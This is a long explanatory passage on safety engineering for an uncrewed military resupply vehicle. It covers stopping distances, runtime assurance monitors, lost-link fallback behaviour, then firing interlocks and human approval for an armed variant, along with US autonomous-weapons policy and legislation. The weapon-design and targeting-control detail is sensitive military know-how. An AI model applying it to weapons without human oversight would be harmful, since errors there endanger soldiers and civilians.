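A programme can use both methods, since MIL-STD-882 calls for a systematic search for hazards but does not tie programmes to one technique. For the soldier in the grass, the hazard log would give the severity as catastrophic and the probability as a range, with the trials and assumptions behind that range. It would also list the STPA scenarios, each with a design rule and a test. The test team could put prone dummies in taller and wetter grass, or have the operator deal with a simulated drone attack during the run. An official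 can learn little from "1 in 200" alone about when the vehicle is dangerous. If the log also states that the miss rate came from dummies in short grass at midday, the official can restrict the vehicle to those conditions or send the team back for more tests.

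## Designing a vehicle that stops, waits or continues predictably

The first remedy for many of the hazards in the resupply vehicle's log is to stop in time. Designers build in several ways of stopping, because one that works when the radio fails may not work when the software fails. They also have the harder task of deciding what the vehicle does after it has stopped.

The *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) contains much of the US Department of Defense's advice on how unmanned vehicles should stop, wait or continue. It defines a safe state as one in which the system poses an acceptable level of risk for its current mode and surroundings. Stopping is therefore not always safe. For example, a vehicle that stops in a ford as the water rises may be lost, and a vehicle blocking the only road out may trap wounded people behind it.

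### Emergency stops

An emergency stop halts the vehicle without relying on the driving software. A wired stop is usually a large red button on the hull. Pressing it breaks a circuit, which cuts power to the motors and lets springs clamp the brakes on. If the brakes needed power to hold, pressing the button would let a vehicle on a slope roll away. Nobody should have to run up to a moving vehicle to press the button, so the wired stop mainly protects soldiers who are loading, unloading or repairing the vehicle.

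A wireless stop lets someone halt the vehicle from a distance, such as the safety observer who follows it in trials. Designers can have the transmitter send a signal several times a second and make the vehicle stop when the signals cease, so that a flat battery halts the vehicle instead of disabling the wireless stop without anyone noticing. In combat, however, an enemy can also halt the vehicle by jamming the signal. A unit may therefore want to disconnect the wireless stop before going to the front, but the vehicle would then differ slightly from the one that testers examined.

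The Department of Defense wants every uncrewed system to have an abort function that puts it into a safe state, and wants that transition specifically tested. If one vehicle in a group ignores a stop order meant for all of them, the operator must be able to stop it individually. Its guide also describes an uncrewed boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat detected the failure and went into its preset safe state, which meant spinning until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch could have stopped it sooner.

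### Stopping distance, speed and separation

An operator can order a stop only while the radio link works. When messages from the operator cease, the vehicle has to brake by itself, and the time it waits before doing so is the link timeout. Suppose the designers set the timeout at 2 seconds. They assume that the vehicle slows by 2 metres per second every second on wet grass, compared with 2.5 on wet earth (all figures illustrative). At 5 metres per second, the stopping distance is

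d = vt + v² / 2a = 5 × 2 + 5² / (2 × 2) = 10 + 6.25 = 16.25 metres

At 10 metres per second, twice the approved speed, the vehicle would cover 20 metres before braking and 25 metres while braking, or 45 metres in total. Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered before braking and quadruples the braking distance.

| Link timeout | Distance at 1.5 m/s | Distance at 5 m/s | Distance at 10 m/s |
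|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1.3 m | 8.8 m | 30 m |
| 1 second | 2.1 m | 11.3 m | 35 m |
| 2 seconds | 3.6 m | 16.3 m | 45 m |
| 5 seconds | 8.1 m | 31.3 m | 75 m |

The battalion wants the vehicle to stop at least 2 metres short of anyone on the track. If the link drops at full speed, a vehicle with a 2-second timeout will keep that margin only if the soldier is more than 18 metres ahead. At the 1.5 metres per second allowed near the ends of the route, 6 metres is enough. Designers could also make the vehicle slow down according to its distance from a person, to just under 3 metres per second at 10 metres.

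But the worst case needs more than 18 metres. Suppose the operator spots a man on the track and orders a stop. The order normally takes 2 seconds to reach the vehicle, but if the link fails just before it arrives, the vehicle keeps going for another 2 seconds before it brakes. By then it has travelled 20 metres at full speed, and it needs 6.25 more to stop, about 26 metres in all. Soldiers who depend on the operator to protect them need the larger separation.

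If the driving software itself recognises the man, it can brake after half a second whether or not the link works. On wet grass the vehicle then needs 8.75 metres to stop, so the software must recognise him from 10.75 metres away. The team's figure of 9.5 metres for wet earth is too short because the requirement applies to every surface within the operating limits.

Slopes make a bigger difference. If grip limits braking to 2 metres per second squared on level wet grass, a 5-degree descent cuts it to about 1.1, and the stopping distance after a lost link rises from 16 to 21 metres. On a descent steeper than about 11 degrees, the vehicle would slide without slowing, yet the operating limits allow 15 degrees. The team has to set a lower limit for wet grass or prove that the brakes and tracks grip better than it assumed.

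A shorter timeout reduces all these distances, but radio links often drop out for a moment. If a run includes 20 gaps longer than half a second and one of them lasts more than 2 seconds, a half-second timeout would cause 20 stops on a road that drones are watching. The designers can separate the decision to brake from the decision to treat the link as lost. The vehicle starts braking after half a second without a message. If messages resume within 2 seconds, it speeds up again, having slowed to no less than 2 metres per second. Otherwise it keeps braking and halts 8.75 metres from where the last message reached it. The vehicle still brakes 20 times, and anyone following close behind has to watch for this.

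DeltaQuad's manual page *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives a default timeout of 60 seconds, after which the company's drone returns. An aircraft in empty sky can usually fly on safely for a minute. In the same time, the resupply vehicle would cover 300 metres of a track that soldiers use.

### Geographic boundaries and rollover

A geographic boundary is a line on the digital map that the vehicle must not cross, for instance around a minefield or a village. The vehicle has to begin braking before it reaches the line. If it needs 8.75 metres to stop and its estimated position may be off by 5 metres, the designers should place the braking line about 14 metres before the boundary. After the vehicle stops, the software should accept orders to drive away from the boundary but not towards it.

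With a position error of 5 metres, a programmed boundary can't keep the vehicle on a track 3 metres wide. It guards against larger mistakes, such as a wrong turn at a junction, but the driving software still has to detect the ditch beside the track. An enemy can also jam the satellite signal or feed the vehicle a false position. If the position estimate shifts by 50 metres, the vehicle will apply the boundary 50 metres from where it should be.

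To prevent rollovers, designers limit the sideways slope and the speed in turns. A vehicle at rest tips when its centre of gravity moves beyond the lower track. If the tracks are 1.2 metres apart and the loaded vehicle's centre of gravity is 0.9 metres above the ground, that happens at about 34 degrees. A tall stack of ammunition that raises the centre to 1.2 metres reduces the angle to about 27 degrees. On a slope at the approved limit of 8 degrees, the vehicle tilts about 14 degrees further if its upper track climbs a 30-centimetre rock. Turning at speed reduces the remaining margin.

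A simple program can compare tilt, speed and turning rate with these limits. In a Department of Defense example, a UGV runs its stability checks on a different processor from its navigation software, so a fault in the navigation software can't disable them. A vehicle that is about to tip may do better to slow down and widen its turn than to stop, because stopping leaves it on the same slope.

### Runtime assurance

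The rollover check is a simple example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified program supervises a complicated one that nobody can verify to the same standard. Such a program can also supervise a human. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. His aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under 10 seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. An automatic system then calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

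On the resupply vehicle, the cycle might run ten times a second:

1. The driving software proposes an action, such as continuing at 5 metres per second.
2. The runtime monitor predicts where the vehicle will be a tenth of a second later if it takes that action.
3. The monitor checks whether the vehicle could still stop from there, at least 2 metres short of the nearest obstacle.
4. If it could, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. If not, the monitor blocks the command and a verified fallback program applies the brakes.

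The check in step 3 is one inequality. The monitor allows the move only if s, the clear distance ahead afterwards, covers the stopping distance plus 2 metres:

s ≥ vt + v² / 2a + 2

On wet grass at full speed, with a half-second delay, the right-hand side is 10.75 metres. Suppose a man is lying 11.5 metres ahead and the driving software has misclassified him as a log that the vehicle can drive over. The next move would leave 11 metres, so the monitor allows it. The following move would leave 10.5 metres, so the monitor blocks it, and the vehicle stops 2.25 metres short of the man.

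The monitor has to look ahead because a crash can become unavoidable before the vehicle touches anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not yet hit the wall, but no brakes can prevent the crash. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes applying the proposed command if the predicted next state is safe, and the backup command otherwise. Engineers call this arrangement a Simplex filter.

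The main attraction of runtime assurance is that engineers can check the monitor and the fallback thoroughly, since together they may amount to a few formulas and a brake command. The check doesn't become harder as the driving software grows more complex, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat it when they change that software. They also warn that runtime assurance adds to confidence in the driving software but can't replace it. If the software keeps steering toward obstacles, the monitor will keep stopping the vehicle and it won't deliver its supplies.

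Designers then have to choose when the driving software gets control back. In an unlatched design, it does so as soon as the vehicle is safe again, while in a latched design the fallback stays in control until some condition is met, such as an order from the operator. An unlatched vehicle might creep towards the man in the grass in jerks, braking and releasing each time the inequality changes. The latched version is easier to anticipate near people, but it needs an operator and a working link.

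A monitor can also be so cautious that the vehicle achieves little. The Department of Defense lists extra complexity and computing load among the drawbacks of runtime assurance, and says that finding the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. For one person on a flat track, the boundary depends only on distance, speed and grip. Slope, load, soft ground and a second person quickly complicate the formula.

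In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to restore some freedom to a mobile robot's main program by giving the robot several verified fallback controllers. The system chooses among them as conditions change, so it doesn't have to plan every recovery around a single cautious controller. They report that the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and when its main controller was a program trained to copy demonstrations. They tested it only on following a path, a much narrower task than crossing a battlefield.

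### When the monitor's data are wrong

All of this depends on the clear distance s, which comes from sensors. If the terrain map records the man as grass and shows 30 metres of clear track, the inequality holds at every step until the vehicle hits him. The monitor, like the path search, can't correct an error in the map, even if engineers have carefully verified its code.

Giving the monitor its own sensor helps if that sensor fails under different conditions from those the driving software uses. A thermal camera may detect a person whom lidar misses, but it may miss them on a hot afternoon, when the ground can be as warm as a body. The Department of Defense asks designers to minimise failures with a common cause. If the monitor and the driving software read the same terrain map, for example, an error in the map could make both fail.

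A monitor can order a stop when a camera goes dark or when two position estimates disagree by more than a set amount. It can't detect a reading that is wrong but plausible. When the tracks lock on wet grass, for instance, their counters read zero while the vehicle is still sliding, and a monitor that relies on those counters will report that the vehicle has stopped.

The figures in the formula can also be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues stress that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. If mud reduces the vehicle's braking from 2 metres per second squared to 1, the monitor still begins braking 11 metres from the man, but the vehicle needs 15 metres to stop and hits him at nearly 3 metres per second. The engineers could use the lower braking figure in the formula, but the monitor would then require 17 metres of clear track everywhere.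 The vehicle would brake more often for bushes and shadows on dry ground, where it doesn't need the extra room.

### What to do after the link is lost

Once the timeout has passed, the vehicle can stop where it is, wait for the link to return, go back, or carry on with the task. An ordinary runtime monitor can't choose between these options. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that earlier filters focus mainly on dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission. For example, after a detour, the resupply vehicle might be 1 kilometre short of the company with 5 kilometres of its 10-kilometre battery range left. Delivering the load and driving home would take another 6 kilometres, so the vehicle would run flat on the way back, even though every metre of the trip could pass a collision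 check.

The best option depends on where the vehicle is and what it is carrying:

| Response | Training with soldiers nearby | Supply run under drone attack | Evacuating a casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and stay | Usually safest, if everyone knows the vehicle will not restart | Leaves a still target and may block the track | Leaves a wounded person in the open |
| Wait, then resume if the link returns | Risky if someone walks up to the vehicle meanwhile | Suits short gaps, preferably under cover | Uses up time that the casualty may not have |
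| Go back | May surprise people who have stepped onto the track behind | Often restores the link, on ground the vehicle has already crossed | May carry the casualty back to the front |
| Continue the task | Nobody can step in if the software misses a person | May deliver the load, or lose the vehicle out of contact | May be best if the way to the rear is short and clear |

On a training ground, stopping is the natural fallback because a stationary vehicle can't run anyone over and an instructor can walk across and restart it. Under fire, the enemy can use the same rule to halt the vehicle where they choose by jamming it there, which also exposes the soldiers who come to recover it. Approval based on training trials is therefore weak evidence that the fallback is safe in combat.

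Returning to the starting point when the link is lost is a sensible rule for a supply run, but on an evacuation it would take the casualty back to where they were wounded. The invented vehicle is not approved to carry casualties, and a unit that wanted to change that would first have to rewrite the vehicle's lost-link behaviour for the trip to the rear.

The Department of Defense lets each programme choose whether its vehicle stops, waits or continues, but asks it to decide in advance, taking account of current orders, the vehicle's location, its surroundings and any damage. In one of the department's examples, a UGV that lost its command signal drove itself to a preset exit point at reduced speed, with sensors to detect obstacles behind it. The resupply vehicle could similarly reverse along its own path to the last place where the radio worked. Returning all the way home from 4 kilometres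 out at 1.5 metres per second would take about 44 minutes.

Several vehicles together can sometimes repair the communication link. In *Communication Network Construction Behaviors for Robotic Convoying*, Noren, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) had robots leave a convoy one at a time to act as radio relays for the rest. They added a recovery behaviour to restore failed links, and demonstrated the system in simulation and on real robots. This method reduces the convoy's carrying capacity somewhat, since a vehicle parked as a relay can't deliver supplies.

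Some link losses are predictable. If the operator knows that the track passes behind a hill for 200 metres, the vehicle can have permission to cross that stretch without a link and stop if contact doesn't return on the far side. The Department of Defense wants systems to distinguish such planned losses from unexpected ones. Even at full speed, nobody can intervene for 40 seconds, so a patrol should first confirm that the stretch is empty.

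Restoring the link can also be dangerous. The radio may hold a resume order that the operator sent before the break and deliver it a minute later, when a soldier is leaning into the cargo bed. The guide advises designers to limit how long such messages remain valid. For the resupply vehicle, the safest rule is to discard every movement order from before the break and require a new one. If the vehicle has stopped near people, the soldier beside it should also have to press the all-clear button that the STPA team called for.

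A unit could load one set of lost-link rules for training and another for combat, but someone may then leave the wrong set in place. The operator's screen should show the active rules before every run, and the soldiers on the route need to know them too.

### Showing soldiers what the vehicle will do

A soldier beside the track can't tell whether a stationary uncrewed vehicle has broken down, is waiting for its link or is about to reverse. Drivers of crewed vehicles can wave or shout to explain. An uncrewed vehicle needs a substitute, such as a coloured light, a text panel, a sound or a recognisable way of moving.

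Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared lights, text, sound and expressive movement as signals from a robot. They filmed a four-legged robot at a crosswalk, turning, passing and starting to move. Each of the 78 videos contained no signal, one signal, or a combination of signals that agreed or conflicted. Each of 210 people watched ten videos online, predicted the robot's next action, and rated their confidence and their trust in the robot.

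Asking people how confident they are in their predictions is useful for safety, because someone who is sure that a robot will wait may step in front of it. But each video averages only about 27 viewings, which is enough to expose a signal that most people misread but far too few to find a rare misreading. People watching clips on a screen are also not tired, under attack or lying with their backs to the vehicle. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) adds real-world studies to online ones, but it builds on research into service robots and robots in factories and warehouses, where flashing lights and beeps don't draw fire.

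On a battlefield, a light or horn may reveal the position of the vehicle and everyone near it. Infrared lights are invisible to the naked eye, but an enemy with night-vision equipment can see them. The vehicle can instead signal through its movement, which reveals nothing extra. If the resupply vehicle detects a soldier 20 metres ahead, it can start braking gently at that distance, at about 0.8 metres per second squared, instead of braking hard at 11 metres. The soldier then has several seconds to see that it is slowing down for him.

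If the driving software controls the light, the light may show "moving off" while the runtime monitor is holding the brakes on. Designers should instead base the signal on the command that the monitor passes to the motors. The light should also change when the link to the operator is lost, so that people nearby know the operator can no longer stop the vehicle.

Consistent rules let soldiers predict what a vehicle will do even when its lights are off. A battalion could require that the vehicle always pause for 5 seconds before it moves off, never reverse faster than walking pace, and never restart beside people until someone presses the all-clear button. Soldiers can practise with these rules until they no longer have to think about them. The Department of Defense asks for common controls and status displays for similar functions, such as manual override and ending a mission. The same reasoning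 applies to behaviour, especially where a unit has vehicles from several makers. If one model stops when it loses its link and another reverses, a soldier who has learned to shelter behind the first could be hit by the second.

The fallback should also be simple enough to predict. Soldiers near a vehicle that chooses among ten responses based on its battery, load, location and damage would have little chance of guessing what it will do, even though it might choose better than a vehicle with only two. For the resupply vehicle, the designers might settle on two responses. Within 100 metres of either end of the route, where people gather, the vehicle would stop and stay where it is. Elsewhere, it would wait one minute and then reverse slowly towards the last place where it had a link.

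## Armed vehicles and the decision to fire

The resupply vehicle's fallback rules determine where it goes when its link fails. If the battalion mounts a machine gun on the vehicle to guard the track, the designers also have to decide who can authorize the gun to fire and what it does when the link fails.

### Driving and firing

A vehicle that drives itself can carry a gun that only a soldier can fire. Even a fixed turret is an autonomous weapon system if it picks its own targets and shoots at them. When a manufacturer calls an armed vehicle "autonomous", buyers therefore need to ask whether it drives itself, picks and shoots at targets itself, or does both.

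Driving and firing still affect each other. When the driving software steers round a crater, it also swings the gun. It may stop the vehicle behind a wall that hides half the street from the gun's camera. Safety engineers therefore have to trace how driving faults affect the gun, even if a soldier fires every shot.

### From detection to firing

An interlock is a device or check that blocks an action until some condition holds, as when a washing machine will not spin with its door open. Designers can put interlocks at several points between the first sight of a target and the shot:

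| Step | What the software may do | What a person decides | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Nothing | Where, when and at what kinds of target the gun may fire | Arming switch |
| Detect and track | Mark moving shapes and follow them | Whether to look more closely | Gun stays disarmed |
| Identify and aim | Suggest a label, such as "person with rifle", and turn the gun | Whether this is a lawful target, and who else is at risk | Firing arc |
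| Authorise | Show the target and ask for a decision | Whether to fire | Authorisation timeout |
| Fire | Hold the aim as the vehicle moves | When to stop | Safe state if the link fails |

When open, the arming switch physically breaks the circuit that fires the gun. On the battalion's vehicle, a soldier could close it with a key after loading, and the operator would then close a second switch remotely. Because the two switches are in series, one soldier's mistake can't arm the gun. But if the driving computer controls both switches, a single fault could close them together.

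The firing arc is the range of directions in which the gun may shoot. Mechanical stops on the turret are reliable, but they limit the gun only in relation to the hull. If the vehicle slides and turns 20 degrees, the permitted arc turns with it, perhaps onto the company's own trench. Software can fix the arc to the map instead, if it has the vehicle's correct heading. A heading error of 3 degrees moves the line of fire by about 16 metres at a range of 300 metres. Bullets that miss travel for a few kilometres, so whoever draws the arc has to consider what lies behind the target.

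An authorisation timeout cancels the operator's approval to fire if the gun hasn't fired within a few seconds. A person can walk 6 metres in 4 seconds, and somebody else may step into the line of fire. Each approval should also cover only one target. Tracking software can confuse two people whose paths cross, which could transfer an approval from a man with a rifle to the farmer walking past him. The safest rule is to cancel the approval whenever the software loses the target, even briefly.

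If the link to the operator fails, the gun has to stop much sooner than the tracks. Suppose it fires 750 rounds a minute, or 12.5 a second, for as long as the operator holds down a button (all figures illustrative). With the driving system's 2-second timeout, it would fire another 25 rounds after the link failed. A 0.2-second timeout would reduce that to two or three. The firing circuit then stays open, even if the link returns, until the operator arms the gun again. A hot barrel can still set off a round left in the chamber, so the safe state also requires an empty chamber and a barrel that points away from people, including while the vehicle reverses to its last point of contact.

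Under these rules, an enemy who jams the link also prevents the gun from firing. This is one of the main military arguments for letting the software select targets and fire without an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) mentions operations without reliable communications as an expected use of such weapons.

### SWORDS in Iraq

The US Army encountered several of these problems with SWORDS, an armed version of the Talon bomb-disposal robot. It sent three to Iraq in 2007. A soldier remotely drove each robot and fired its machine gun, and the software did not select targets.

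Wired reported in August 2007 that earlier versions of the robot had sometimes spun out of control, and that orders sent over a weak link could arrive up to eight seconds late. Before the deployment, engineers made the robot ignore late orders. They also added a kill switch and a three-part arming process with physical and electronic safeties.

In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, a senior Army acquisition official, told a robotics conference that an armed robot's gun had started moving when nobody intended it to. Popular Mechanics published his remark, and other outlets and blogs exaggerated it. No reliable evidence supports their claims that a robot had aimed at American soldiers, or even opened fire on them, and that the Army had pulled the robots out as a result. The robots were still in Iraq at the time.

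Foster-Miller, the manufacturer, acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the Army certified the robot as safe in 2006. It blamed one on a loose wire and another on a broken solder joint. In the third, testers left a robot on a steep slope for hours until its motor overheated and shut off, and the robot slid down. The company had an interest in making the faults sound minor, and it didn't make clear which, if any, moved the gun. But all three were ordinary electrical or mechanical failures, and such failures can make an armed robot dangerous even if a person makes every decision to fire.

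### Whether an approval click is real control

In many designs, the software finds a target and the operator must approve the shot. Suppose the software on the battalion's vehicle marks a man 300 metres away as "person with rifle", and the operator has 5 seconds to respond. The video arrives half a second late, turning to the alert takes a second, and pressing the button takes another half-second, which leaves the operator 3 seconds for judgement.

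Suppose an operator sees a man with a rifle 300 metres away, through a camera whose picture is 1,920 pixels wide. At a viewing angle of 40 degrees the picture covers 218 metres, so the man is about 4 pixels wide and his rifle is less than a pixel thick. The operator can't tell it from a spade. If the camera zooms in to 4 degrees, the man is about 46 pixels wide and the operator may be able to recognise the rifle. But the picture then covers only 21 metres, so it leaves out two children standing 15 metres to his left. The operator needs both views to decide whether to fire, but has time for one at most.

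A high detection rate can make approving a shot seem safer than it is. Suppose the software flags 95 percent of armed fighters and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilians. On a test range with 100 people playing fighters and 100 playing civilians, only 2 of its 97 alerts are wrong. In a village with 5 fighters and 200 civilians, it flags about five fighters and four civilians. An operator who learned on the range that the alerts are nearly always right would then approve shots at four civilians.

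A minute may not be enough time for operators to catch a system's mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraq–Kuwait border, killing both crew. The software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers operating the battery approved the launch. A British board of inquiry found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

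Requiring the operator to click before the gun fires still has some value. The gun does not fire if nobody responds, and the operator can reject obvious mistakes, such as a cow labelled as a target. The click is most useful when the operator has information that the software lacks, such as a radio call just received from a friendly patrol in the same field. An operator who sees only the software's picture and label has little basis for rejecting the label.

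Testers can measure how much control operators have, for example by giving them 200 alerts, 40 of them deliberately wrong, at the pace expected in combat. An operator who rejects 38 of the wrong alerts is controlling the gun, but if the operator rejects only 4, the approval step mostly delays firing. Testers also have to count the correct alerts that operators reject. If the results are poor, the battalion can allow more time, add a second camera, or restrict the gun to targets that are easier to judge, such as drones.

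### What US policy requires

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, however well they drive themselves, so the resupply vehicle comes under it only once somebody mounts the gun. The categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
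- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but an operator can watch and stop it.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that the appropriate level may differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. The directive contains no general rule that a human must be "in the loop", which usually means that a person chooses or approves each target, although news reports often say it does. The Congressional Research Service points out that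 US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

A commander might therefore meet the requirement by choosing an area, a time and a type of target, after checking who is likely to be there. A commander who spends an hour studying a map may exercise more judgement than an operator who has 3 seconds to decide whether to press a button. But the decision stays sound only while the facts behind it remain true, and these could change if, for example, a family walks into the area ten minutes later.

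Officials sometimes describe practice in stricter terms than the policy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same report describes new targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, under which AI is expected to start actions while humans monitor it. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed HALO Act is closer to a true in-the-loop law because it would give a human commander the final say over an autonomous weapon's actions, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats want a military AI restriction law following Anthropic's Pentagon fallout*.

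The directive is more specific about testing. Programmes must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator for further input. An authorisation timeout and a firing arc help keep it within those limits. The controls must make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, and the services must certify that operators have had the right training. Safety engineers must apply MIL-STD-882E, so the gun's hazards go into the same log as the vehicle's.

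The policy sets no maximum rate of wrong targets and no minimum time for a decision. It assigns oversight of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the Pentagon's research and engineering chief.

### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. For the battalion's gun, the rules work out roughly as follows:

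| How the gun works | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier aims and fires it remotely | Semi-autonomous at most | No |
| A soldier selects a target, and the software tracks it and fires | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The software shoots down drones that attack the vehicle while a soldier supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| The software selects and shoots at people while a soldier supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
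| The software selects and shoots at people with nobody supervising | Autonomous | Yes |

The drone case falls under an exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed remote-controlled or autonomous vehicles against "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. Similar exemptions cover the defence of bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and another covers certain non-lethal weapons used against equipment. Exempt weapons do not need review by the three officials, but they still need testing and legal review. Bullets that miss a drone pose the same risk to people where they land, with or without the officials' review.

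Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the review if the military does not *intend* them to act autonomously in any mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can now operate autonomously but remain semi-autonomous in service only because doctrine and policy require it. Changing a setting or an order may be enough to make such a weapon autonomous. The directive requires review when someone turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one, but a unit under attack may not stop to ask for it. Designers can reduce the temptation to skip the review by leaving the autonomous firing mode out of the software.

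The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", but the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the review is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to comment when reporters asked about particular weapons that year.

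### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also directs national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI, rigorously test the AI they adopt, and make sure it is reliable and controllable.

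The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive had appeared in public reporting by early December 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a timetable dated 30 November for the new command but mentions no revision. The Pentagon may have finished one without publicising it. By law it must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the notice need not become public at once. The 2023 text remains the one to work from when designing an armed vehicle.

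Supporters of a revision point to different gaps. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still apply the definition mainly to drones and munitions, although the software that directs them may soon choose the targets. For example, a battalion's command software might pick a target from drone video and send its position to an armed vehicle, which then fires at that position. A review of the vehicle alone would miss how the target was chosen. CSIS wants the directive to cover any software whose actions can lead to a kill. The example is persuasive, but such a wide scope could also include maps and intelligence tools, and three senior officials can't examine all of them closely.

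Just Security proposes narrower changes, starting with the phrase "specific target group". Suppose a commander approves a drone attack on a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. This question would arise more often with ground vehicles, which travel more slowly and so give their targets more time to move.

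A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict American forces. He asked what safeguards would prevent this and whether the Pentagon had studied the threat. With no new text to examine, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether he was right about the revision. Either way, his point about deception applies to the battalion's vehicle, because an enemy who learns what makes the software label someone "person with rifle" could try to make the vehicle fire on the wrong people.

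### What Congress may add

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included its own rules for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also log failures and near misses in a central repository. The repository could be the most useful part for safety engineers, who now have few public records of how such weapons fail.

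The draft also calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. On an uncrewed vehicle, manual control may itself fail, for example when the link to the operator breaks. A gun that automatically goes safe when this happens protects people better than one that stays armed until the operator makes it safe.

The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators, Coons and Reed (2026). As introduced, the bill would make approvals expire after three years. But it would not require a human in the loop for every weapon, because it would exempt one that no human continuously monitors if the defense secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defense committee objected within 30 days.

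None of this appears to be law yet. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the committee sent its bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The House draft lacked comparable requirements for human oversight, according to *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*, a statement by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours such requirements. In mid-November the two chambers had not settled the final bill, and Senator Tim Kaine expected them to resolve it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the final bill omits the provisions, they may well return. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

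### International talks and the legal review of new weapons

Members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter summary of reports by Reuters, the Guardian and others. The instrument may not be binding, and any member can block it. For now, the result changes nothing for armed ground vehicles. A future agreement would probably not cover a gun that a soldier aims and fires remotely either, because the talks concern weapons that can select and kill without a human making the final decision.

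Existing law requires many countries to check new weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine and Russia are parties to the protocol, but the United States and Israel are not. Directive 3000.09 still requires American lawyers to review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the US military intends to acquire or modify.

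An ordinary machine gun with ordinary ammunition passes such a review easily. Adding software that identifies targets makes it harder, because the lawyers need to know whether soldiers can direct the weapon at fighters and keep it off civilians. For the battalion's vehicle, they would need test results on at least these points:

- How often the software labels civilians, medics, wounded soldiers and people who are surrendering as targets, at the ranges and in the light where the battalion expects to use it.
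- How often operators reject those wrong labels in the time they will actually have.
- Where the bullets land when the vehicle is moving or its heading is wrong.
- What the gun does when the link fails while it is firing.

An overall accuracy figure could hide errors in the cases that matter most. Software that is right 98 percent of the time might fail mainly on people with their hands up, so testers have to report accuracy separately for each group.

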